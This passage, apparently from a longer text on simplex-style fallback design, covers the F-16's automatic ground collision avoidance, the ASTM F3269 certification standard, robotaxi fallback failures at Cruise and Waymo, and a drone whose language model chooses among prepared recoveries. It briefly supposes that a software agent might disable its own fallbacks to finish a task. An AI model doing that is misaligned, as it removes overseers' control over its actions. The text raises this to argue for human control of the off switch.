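The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) since 2014. Its fallback library has a single entry. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, flies one fixed manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The design is a form of simplex with a human as the primary controller, and unlike most of the systems in the last section, it has a long record outside the laboratory.

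In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. During the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student says that he woke up, saw the ground coming and started to pull up, but the recovery had already begun.

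### How the system decides to act

The first version, from the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. In 1992, engineers replaced it with a digital map of terrain heights, on which the system locates the aircraft by GPS. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, describe the steps that the current version repeats throughout the flight:

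1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the recovery now, by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g.
2. It scans the map in a fan-shaped area ahead. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.
3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
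4. It lays the predicted path over this side view. If they touch anywhere, the flight control software flies the manoeuvre.

The third step is cautious because it treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it were straight ahead. The first step matters most for the pilot. A pilot diving at a target is on course for the ground the whole time, but the system does nothing as long as an immediate recovery would still clear the terrain. This check is the simplex test for whether the machine is still recoverable, and Auto GCAS performs it by simulating its only fallback.

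Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° over flat ground at 400 knots (675 feet per second) and needs one second to level its wings. It descends 338 feet in that second. If it then pulls up at constant speed *V* from a dive angle γ, with a pull of *n* times gravity, it loses a further

*h* = (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)].

With *g* = 32.2 feet per second squared and a 5 g pull, *h* is 466 feet, so the recovery must start at least 804 feet above the ground. A 3 g recovery would have to start at about 1,255 feet, and the pilot would lose 450 feet of usable airspace. A real F-16 needs more height than these calculations give, because the pull takes time to build up and the software adds a safety buffer.

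The system ends the manoeuvre as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain. It tells the pilot when it takes and returns control. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or start it by hand. If the pilot were still unconscious afterwards and the aircraft began to sink again, the same test would presumably trigger another recovery.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

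Griffin and colleagues list three top-level requirements in order of precedence. The system must not cause an accident, must not prevent pilots from carrying out their mission, and must prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might violate either of the first two requirements, the system stays inactive.

Auto GCAS does not act during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could hit the tanker, or during landing, when the pilot means to approach the ground. It also stays off if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, if its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or if a component the system depends on has failed. If the navigation system gave a wrong reading of which way was up, for example, the recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

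Hobbs and colleagues report that ranking collision avoidance last was critical to the system's acceptance. The order also makes sense because pilots rarely fly into the ground. When Auto GCAS wrongly stays off, the pilot is no worse off than without it, whereas a wrong activation can kill a pilot who was safe. The argument weakens if the primary controller is often dangerous. For a coding agent that did serious harm in one improvised recovery out of twenty, as in the invented example in the first section, a fallback that stayed off in uncertain cases would be much harder to defend.

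### Why it acts at the last moment

The Air Force had already tried several warning systems with lights and sounds. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it is often unnecessary, and Griffin and colleagues say that pilots learned to ignore such warnings. Other pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent these accidents either, and neither total nor recent flying experience predicted who would have one. An automatic system can wait to act until the pilot could no longer react in time.

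To decide how late Auto GCAS should take over, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated the timing and their anxiety. The engineers expressed the results as "time available", which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground. They set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS takes over with less time available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

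In the example dive, the aircraft descends 506 feet in 1.5 seconds. Auto GCAS therefore has to act between 1,310 and 804 feet, and the pilot keeps full control above 1,310 feet. The system removes almost no capability, because it prevents only flying that an alert pilot would not do.

False activations have to be very rare because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so, and they would then lose the protection on every later flight. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection but fewer interruptions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, having the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

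By the first section's definition, this library isn't really closed. It works anyway because pilots want to avoid the ground as much as the designers want them to. A software agent that could disable its own fallbacks might do so to finish its task, so a person would have to control the off switch.

### Tests and service record

The United States and Sweden demonstrated a version of the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on an F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive for the whole fleet. Upgrades to the F-16s between 2000 and 2005 let Auto GCAS run without new hardware. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports that the main test programme ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours.

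With no failures in 1,670 attempts, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.18% (3 ÷ 1,670). That figure applies to test conditions, in which conscious crews fly towards the ground on purpose. Engineers continued to adjust the path predictions and altitude buffers after 2010 to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Thuloweit adds that the test squadron was also testing fixes for problems found in the field.

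Hobbs and colleagues date the system's entry into service to autumn 2014, although Thuloweit says installation began in 2013. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The latest count, given in December 2026 by the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, is at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Lockheed Martin also helped develop the system, and the executive was announcing a contract to install it on Israel's F-16s, but the figure is plausible because it is only one aircraft and one pilot higher than the laboratory's.

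Counting saves takes some judgement. There is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious, but if he was awake, investigators have to decide whether he would have pulled up in time. The Air Force Safety Center credited the software with recoveries in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021, but Lockheed Martin considered only one of them a definite save, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022).

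### Accidents outside its coverage

Auto GCAS addresses what aviators call controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. These accidents make up 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), and the Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of them. Its coverage therefore depends on what one counts:

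| Accidents counted | Share that Auto GCAS can prevent |
|---|---|
| Controlled flight into terrain | 98% |
| All F-16 pilot deaths | about 74% (0.98 × 75%) |
| All aircraft losses | about 25% (0.98 × 26%) |

Griffin and colleagues say that the tested version would have prevented every past F-16 accident of this type that happened with the landing gear up. Some of the remaining 2% may have happened with the gear down, since the system does not act during landings.

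The manoeuvre can't help an aircraft that can no longer fly. An F-16 crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026, and radio traffic suggested it had struck a bird (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*). Preventing mid-air collisions, which Griffin and colleagues say make up about a quarter of the F-16's operational accidents, requires a separate system.

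In 2012, about 1,400 F-16s, including 400 in the US Air Force, could not run Auto GCAS because their flight control computers were analogue and had no software to update. Replacing the computers would have cost too much, and changing the analogue circuits would have meant retesting the whole flight control system. Griffin and colleagues instead put digital processors into spare slots. Commands from these processors were added to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before the signals reached the analogue circuits. Two computers had been converted by the time they wrote, and one had passed its first environmental tests.

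### What certifying a fallback requires

Auto GCAS is a military system, and a civil aircraft maker that wanted something similar would need an aviation authority to approve it. The main standard for this is ASTM International's F3269. The first edition, in 2017, was for unmanned aircraft. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly intended for them but may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

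F3269 calls simplex's advanced controller the "complex function", which may be commercial software with no safety paperwork. Only the parts that keep it within bounds need to be "assured", meaning the maker has enough evidence that they meet the required level of rigour. One of ASTM's examples is a ground collision avoidance system in which the pilot is the unassured function.

| Part in F3269 | Rough equivalent in the F-16 | Must it be assured? |
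|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The pilot | No |
| Input manager, which checks incoming data | Checks on navigation and other components | Yes |
| Safety monitor, which detects danger and selects a recovery | Path prediction and comparison with the terrain | Yes |
| Switch, which passes on commands from one source | Software that overrides the pilot's commands | Yes |
| Recovery function | The roll and pull-up | Yes |

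The assured parts need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper that Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group wrote about the revision. If a failure of the autopilot could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and recovery must all meet the strictest level. The maker still saves effort because these parts are usually much simpler than the autopilot and change less often. A company could retrain its neural network after the aircraft was certified and need to change little in the certification.

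The maker also has to establish where the protection works. For each recovery function, engineers determine the set of operating conditions in which they can show that it keeps the aircraft safe. They do the same for each monitor and the conditions in which it can detect trouble. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the sets for the recoveries and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on those for the monitors, the coverage is

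*D* = (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

Each permitted condition needs at least one recovery and at least one monitor. A hypothetical drone might fly at up to 100 km/h, with a hovering recovery that works below 30 km/h, a circling recovery that works above 40 km/h, and a monitor that works up to 90 km/h. Its coverage would be 0–30 and 40–90 km/h. F3269 allows an aircraft to operate only within its coverage, so this drone could not go from hovering to cruising, because it would have to pass through the gap between 30 and 40 km/h. Its makers would have to develop another recovery or extend one of the two they have. This is a stricter use of coverage than in the first section, where a blocked task without a matching entry went to the last resort.

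Several other rules cover the handover. Engineers have to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, make sure the recovery is ready when the monitor selects it, and prevent dangerous jolts during the switch. If there are several recoveries, the monitor needs a way to prioritize them, such as choosing the one with the least risky outcome. F3269 also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and advises against using the architecture to compensate for a badly designed complex function.

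According to Griffin and colleagues, the F-16 software that commands the manoeuvre must meet flight safety standards and run on redundant computers, since it can override the pilot. The path prediction and the map may run on ordinary avionics without a backup, as long as monitors in the flight control system check that they are working properly before any recovery. This is reasonable when a failure only turns the protection off and leaves a trained pilot flying, but on an unmanned aircraft the same failure would leave an unassured program flying with nothing to correct its mistakes.

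Meeting the standard is not enough to get an aircraft certified. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed on certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took part in the work, and one of its software specialists, Mike Vukas, contributed an example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, an assured recovery takes over, with the pilot as a second fallback.

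EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has a category for unmanned flights in which the requirements depend on the risk of each operation. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that would fly only over unpopulated areas. If it left its permitted area, the assured parts would end the flight before the drone reached people on the ground. This approved fallback may sacrifice the aircraft, which would make no sense in an F-16 but can be the safest choice when nobody is on board.

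### Why one manoeuvre is enough

The F-16 needs only one fallback procedure because its system handles a single hazard, the ground, which doesn't move. Engineers know the aircraft's physics well enough to predict the manoeuvre, and climbing is almost always safe because there is seldom anything above the aircraft to hit. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed manoeuvre needs less computing than finding the best escape path for each situation, and that it can be verified in advance. Pilots also trust it more easily because they are trained to fly it themselves.

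If one of these conditions is missing, the library needs more procedures. Designs for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less agile aircraft include three or more manoeuvres, probably because an aircraft that can't climb over a ridge may still be able to turn away from it. The F-16's companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions has nine, because the other aircraft moves and may be above. A software agent's situation is even less like the F-16's, since an expired password and a full disk need different repairs and no command is as reliably safe as climbing.

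A system with several manoeuvres needs a way to choose among them, but a simple rule can be enough. The system waits until just before the last workable manoeuvre would stop working, then performs it. If turning left must begin within one second, turning right within two and climbing within three, it climbs just before the three seconds are up. Adding a manoeuvre can make the system less intrusive, because it never has to act earlier and can sometimes act later.

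Adding protection against another hazard is harder, because escaping one hazard can lead into another. An aircraft near the ground might dive to avoid a mid-air collision and hit the terrain. Developers have combined the two F-16 systems so that the software rules out such manoeuvres, but Hobbs and colleagues say that this kind of integration greatly increases cost and development time. The cheaper option is to keep the systems separate and deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft designed this way might avoid a hillside by flying into forbidden airspace, even if another manoeuvre would have avoided both.

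## Driverless cars that stop when they cannot continue

Unlike an F-16, a driverless car in trouble can stop, but no single way of stopping is nearly always safe. Halting in a side street may only inconvenience a few residents, while halting in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a pile-up. Developers therefore give the car several ways to stop and a selector, which is software that chooses between them. The F-16 can do without a selector because its pull-up is nearly always safe. Companies now run thousands of driverless cars as taxis on public roads, and recall filings and news reports record a good deal of what goes wrong.

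### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call the state in which the car should end up the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as the condition to which a person or the automated driving system brings a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. The 2021 edition adds that the vehicle must be stable and stopped. The definition gives no test for whether a stop is good enough in a given situation, and Stanford CIS (2022), a technology-law centre at Stanford University, called the term ambiguous.

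A robotaxi's fallback library usually contains some version of these entries:

- **Stop in the lane.** The car needs little more than working brakes, but it blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it.
- **Pull over.** The car leaves the traffic and parks. To do this safely, it needs working steering and sensors, a place to go and a clear path.
- **Ask a remote worker.** The car sends its camera images to a person, who answers a question or suggests a route. The car often stands still while it waits, so a slow answer turns this fallback into a stop in the lane.

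The right fallback procedure depends on what has failed and where. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, gives the example of a car that has a minor sensor fault on a highway and might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) might halt immediately. A standard from ISO (2024), the international standards body, distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, and covers how a car decides between them and switches from one to the other.

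The law leaves most decisions about fallbacks to the companies. UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person sits ready to take over. If the person has not responded at least ten seconds after being asked to take over, the car must put on its hazard lights and slow to a stop, normally in its lane. The regulation does not cover robotaxis, and the United States has no federal standard that prescribes a fallback for them. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report crashes and recall defective software, and the states decide whether the cars may operate. California requires an autonomous car to be able to come to a complete stop if nobody takes control. American regulators therefore tend to examine the choice between fallbacks only after a poor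 choice has been made on the road.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, which is a reason for caution about the finding that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. This relationship matters less for the account of what the car did next, because that account reflects badly on Cruise and the company also gave it to the regulator.

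According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's findings, the robotaxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. Its left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. By then, most of her body was out of the lidar's view. A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but, according to Electrek (2024), never classified or tracked them.

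The car had now stopped and should have stayed where it was. But the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It moved about 6 metres forward at 12.4 km/h, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. This would have taken only a few seconds, leaving a remote worker almost no chance to intervene.

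NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed five weeks later, describes how the software chose what to do after a collision. One component, the Collision Detection Subsystem, both detected collisions and selected the response. It could have the car pull over out of traffic, or stop and remain stationary, depending on who else was in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

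Pulling over was a legitimate procedure. After another car has scraped the robotaxi's side, it gets the passengers out of traffic and clears the lane. The trigger also worked, since there had been a collision. The error was that the selector picked the wrong procedure. The right one was already in the library, so a larger library would not have helped.

A condition on the pull-over, like the environment check in the PocketOS example, might have helped. A robotaxi could stay stopped after a crash until it had accounted for every person it had detected nearby just before. This robotaxi had detected the other car hitting the woman and had then lost track of her. Such a check would not depend on whether the software had classified the impact correctly.

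### When a stopped car may move again

The selector also has to allow for the fact that its two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Let *q* be the probability that somebody is under the car, *m* the harm done by moving in that case, and *k* the harm done by blocking the lane. Moving has an expected harm of *qm* and staying has a harm of *k*, so the car should pull over only if

*q* < *k*/*m*.

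If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stay put unless it estimates at least a 99.9% chance that nobody is underneath. A selector that acted only on the most likely type of collision could pull over despite a 40% chance that a person was under the wheels. On a busy freeway, staying put is more harmful because it endangers the car's own passengers, so the threshold for moving can be somewhat lower. A rule that the car must always stay put after a collision would be easier to verify, but it would be wrong on a busy freeway.

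Cruise's recall covered 950 cars. The company searched its historical driving data and ran extensive simulations to find out when the fault could recur, which took about three weeks because the circumstances were so rare. To fix the fault, Cruise updated the Collision Detection Subsystem. With the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. As far as the recall report shows, Cruise changed how the software selects a response but did not change the two responses. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the update never had a long trial in cars without safety drivers.

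Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reports that Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing alone would be a poor way to find a fault that rare. Engineers have to construct difficult situations and check both which procedure the selector picks and whether each procedure works once started.

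Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had then dragged her, according to Fortune (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A log entry of "collision, vehicle stopped" would have accurately described only the first half of the event, so a useful record of a fallback has to include which procedure the selector chose and everything the car did until the end.

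### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity. Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. The workers fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo does not give the number of requests or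 the length of the delays, so the 7,000 successful crossings are not enough to calculate a success rate.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked during smaller outages. An example with invented numbers shows why they could fail abruptly in a large one. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and ten remote workers, who each need half a minute per request and can together answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each moving car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the workers receive about five requests a minute and answer each one promptly.

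In the power cut, each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes. If all 500 cars kept moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but only 20 can be answered, so a queue forms. It grows until 300 cars are waiting and the 200 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. Each car then waits 15 minutes (300 ÷ 20) for an answer. In general, with *N* cars, *C* answers a minute and *T* minutes between a moving car's requests, about *N* − *CT* cars end up waiting for *N*/*C* − *T* minutes each, provided that *N*/*T* is greater than *C*.

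| | Minutes between a moving car's requests | Answers per minute | Cars waiting, of 500 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 20 | 2 or 3 | 0.5 minutes |
| Power cut | 10 | 20 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Power cut, half the requests | 20 | 20 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the workers | 10 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |

A single car tested in the same power cut would pause for half a minute every ten minutes, and any reviewer would approve that. The fallback fails only because hundreds of cars need the same few workers at once. Simplex relies on the fallback being safe in every state where the system may invoke it, and for a fleet, that state has to include what the other cars are doing.

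The example also understates the problem, because it assumes that the other 200 cars keep moving normally. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent. A worker who answered requests in order of arrival might spend the first ten minutes on cars that could not move because others were still blocking them.

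Waymo eventually replaced the individual fallbacks with one for the whole fleet. When city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, it paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company then began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark signals "more decisively". In the example, this corresponds to halving the requests, which requires no extra staff but means that the cars cross more junctions without human confirmation. Part of the solution was therefore to use the cautious fallback less. Since July 2026, California law has also let emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the instruction on to its fleet within two minutes.

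Stopping also causes problems that crash counts leave out. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues argue in *When Stopping Fails* (2026) that safety frameworks for driverless cars still focus on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping when the car is uncertain. They accept that this reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but conclude from incidents in cities that it doesn't ensure that a car fits safely into streets that people manage. For example, a police officer can wave a confused human driver out of the way, but a stalled robotaxi that doesn't understand the gesture has to wait for someone who does.

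Software agents can also overload the people they hand over to. If a cloud outage blocks hundreds of agents at once, their requests for help all go to the same engineers, who are probably busy with the outage. A company can prepare by limiting how many agents may wait for a person and choosing in advance which ones should shut down instead.

### Closed freeway lanes

A library of fallback procedures helps only if the car detects that it needs a fallback. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road workers had closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, covers the spring incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the autumn incidents.

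| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Updated the software again on 6 November |
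| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Paused freeway rides on 11 November and filed a recall on 19 November |

The July report gives two possible causes for the May incidents. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, in which case the trigger never fired. Others may have recognised it but given higher priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A better detector would not have helped in that case, because the car had the right information but ranked its options badly. The report's "and/or" leaves open how many cars belong to each group. The November recall notice, as Wilkins quotes it, refers to "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which puts more weight on recognition but also leaves the split unclear.

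Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher among the hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. It also let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down is a sensible fallback for doubtful cases because it does little harm if there is no construction zone. But it works only if the car detects a possible zone, so a car that mistakes the zone for an ordinary empty lane will keep its speed and won't request help.

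A second source of information could reveal what the sensors miss. The F-16's collision avoidance system looks up the terrain on a stored map, so it doesn't have to detect a mountain. Waymo made a comparable change for planned roadworks, which it can learn about in advance. Unlike terrain, though, lanes can be opened or closed overnight, so a list of closures will always be somewhat incomplete.

Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return of freeway rides in late July. The eleven incidents in October and November all happened after every affected car had received the June update. The update therefore did not end such incidents, though it may have made them rarer. Nobody outside the company can tell without figures for the miles driven on freeways before and after it. NHTSA is examining whether an earlier update similarly failed to stop Waymo's cars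 from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

On 6 November, the day after three cars entered a closure on US Route 101, another Waymo car met a traffic break in San Francisco, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. If its software did not recognise the traffic break, it may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles that it could overtake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

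Two other recalls in 2026 involved cars that did notice the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might detect a flooded lane on a faster road but respond too weakly, slowing down without stopping. The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something temporarily blocked its view of him. It then apparently treated the instruction to stay stopped as over. In a simplex system, a stricter condition for returning control prevents this mistake. Waymo had finished updating its cars to correct the problem on 6 November.

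As of 30 November, Waymo had no fix for the closed-lane defect, Rivers reports. The recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies, but the state has given no date. For now, the remedy is to keep the driverless cars off freeways. The F3269 aviation standard similarly limits an aircraft to situations its fallback procedures cover, but Waymo discovered the gap in its coverage while its cars were carrying passengers on the road.

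### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo responds to criticism by saying that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo counts the crashes its cars have without a human driver, regardless of fault, and divides them by the miles driven. It then compares this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police crash reports and traffic data. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

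Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars have about 18, including any caused by a badly chosen fallback. This is a strong reason not to judge the cars by their worst moments. If a city banned them because they sometimes stall, and people drove the same trips themselves, more people would probably be injured.

The comparison has several limits. Waymo carried it out itself, and the human crash rate has to include an estimate of the minor crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Most of the miles come from city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025 and has suspended them twice since, so the average is weak evidence about freeways. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. The rate for American drivers is roughly one death per 80 million miles, which would mean only three or four deaths over the distance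 that Waymo analysed.

The comparison also leaves out failures that don't end in a crash. The eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not raise Waymo's crash rate, although construction workers may have been standing a few metres away. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance during a power cut would not raise it either.

Even a terrible fallback error may hardly change such an average if it is rare enough. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have 1,080 and Waymo's cars about 194. If Waymo's software also had Cruise's fault, at the higher of Cruise's two estimated rates, the cars would run into that situation 27 times, raising the total to 221. Waymo could still report about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

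## A drone whose language model picks among prepared recoveries

Cruise's software picked the wrong fallback because it misclassified a collision. A rule-based selector works only for the categories its engineers anticipated, and they can't anticipate every situation. Language models contain some information about most unusual situations, so several research groups have tried them as selectors. The model interprets the situation and chooses a fallback, but it cannot invent one.

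*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presented an early design called AESOP. The main problem was that language models in 2024 needed several seconds to reason through an answer, and by then a moving drone might have passed the last point from which it could reach a safe landing site. AESOP therefore pairs a slow model with a fast one.

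### A fast detector and a slow selector

Engineers first record what the robot observes while it works normally. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, converts each description into a vector *eᵢ*. In flight, an object detector lists what the camera sees, and the embedding model converts that list into a vector *e*. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

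*s*(*e*) = −maxᵢ [*e* · *eᵢ* / (‖*e*‖ ‖*eᵢ*‖)].

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A score near −1 means the robot has seen something almost identical before, and a higher score means the scene is less familiar.

To set the threshold τ, the software also uses the stored observations. It scores each one against all the others and picks the lowest value with at least a fraction α of the scores at or below it. Sinha and colleagues mostly used α = 95%, so about one normal observation in twenty would set off an alarm. At ten observations a second, that averages one false alarm every two seconds, though the alarms would come in bursts because consecutive images are nearly the same.

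If *s*(*e*) exceeds τ, the trigger fires and a larger language model receives a description of the scene and the task. It can answer 0 to continue, or a number from 1 to *d* to choose a recovery region that engineers have prepared, such as a second landing site or a patch of air to hover in. The drone must be able to stay in a region once it enters, as in simplex's recoverable set. Ordinary control software does all the flying, so the model can't send the drone anywhere else.

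While the model works, the flight controller has to keep the regions within reach. It plans a path to the goal and one to each available region, carries out the first command, then plans again. Before an alarm, all the paths must share their next command, so that no step towards the goal cuts off the available regions. After an alarm, the recovery paths must be identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the model should take to answer. The drone follows the shared part until the answer arrives, then branches off.

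Sinha and colleagues prove that at least one region always stays within reach, and that the drone reaches the model's chosen region within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm, where *T* is the number of steps the controller plans ahead. The proof assumes the model answers within *K* steps. The proof still holds if the controller lets some regions go out of reach during normal flight, in which case the model chooses among the rest.

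### A landing site on fire

Suppose a delivery drone is about to land on a roof that turns out to be burning. Its ordinary software may still be able to land there, because the fire does not affect its estimate of the landing site's position. The engineers have prepared two recovery regions, a car park and an open field.

This example uses invented similarities to show how the detector might work with a threshold of −0.90. A clear roof has a similarity of 0.96 to the closest stored observation, so its score is −0.96 and the alarm stays off. The burning roof has a similarity of only 0.81, so its score is −0.81, which is above the threshold, and the alarm goes off.

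In one of the simulations, *K* was 1.5 seconds and the controller planned 4 seconds ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds, so the drone spends up to 1.5 seconds on the shared part of its two recovery paths. During that time it usually slows down and descends, since flying fast towards the field could put the car park out of reach. If the model outputs "field", the drone reaches it within 4.1 seconds of the alarm. If something harmless set off the alarm, such as an unfamiliar but empty roof, the model can output "continue", and the drone loses only a little time.

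### The tests in 2024

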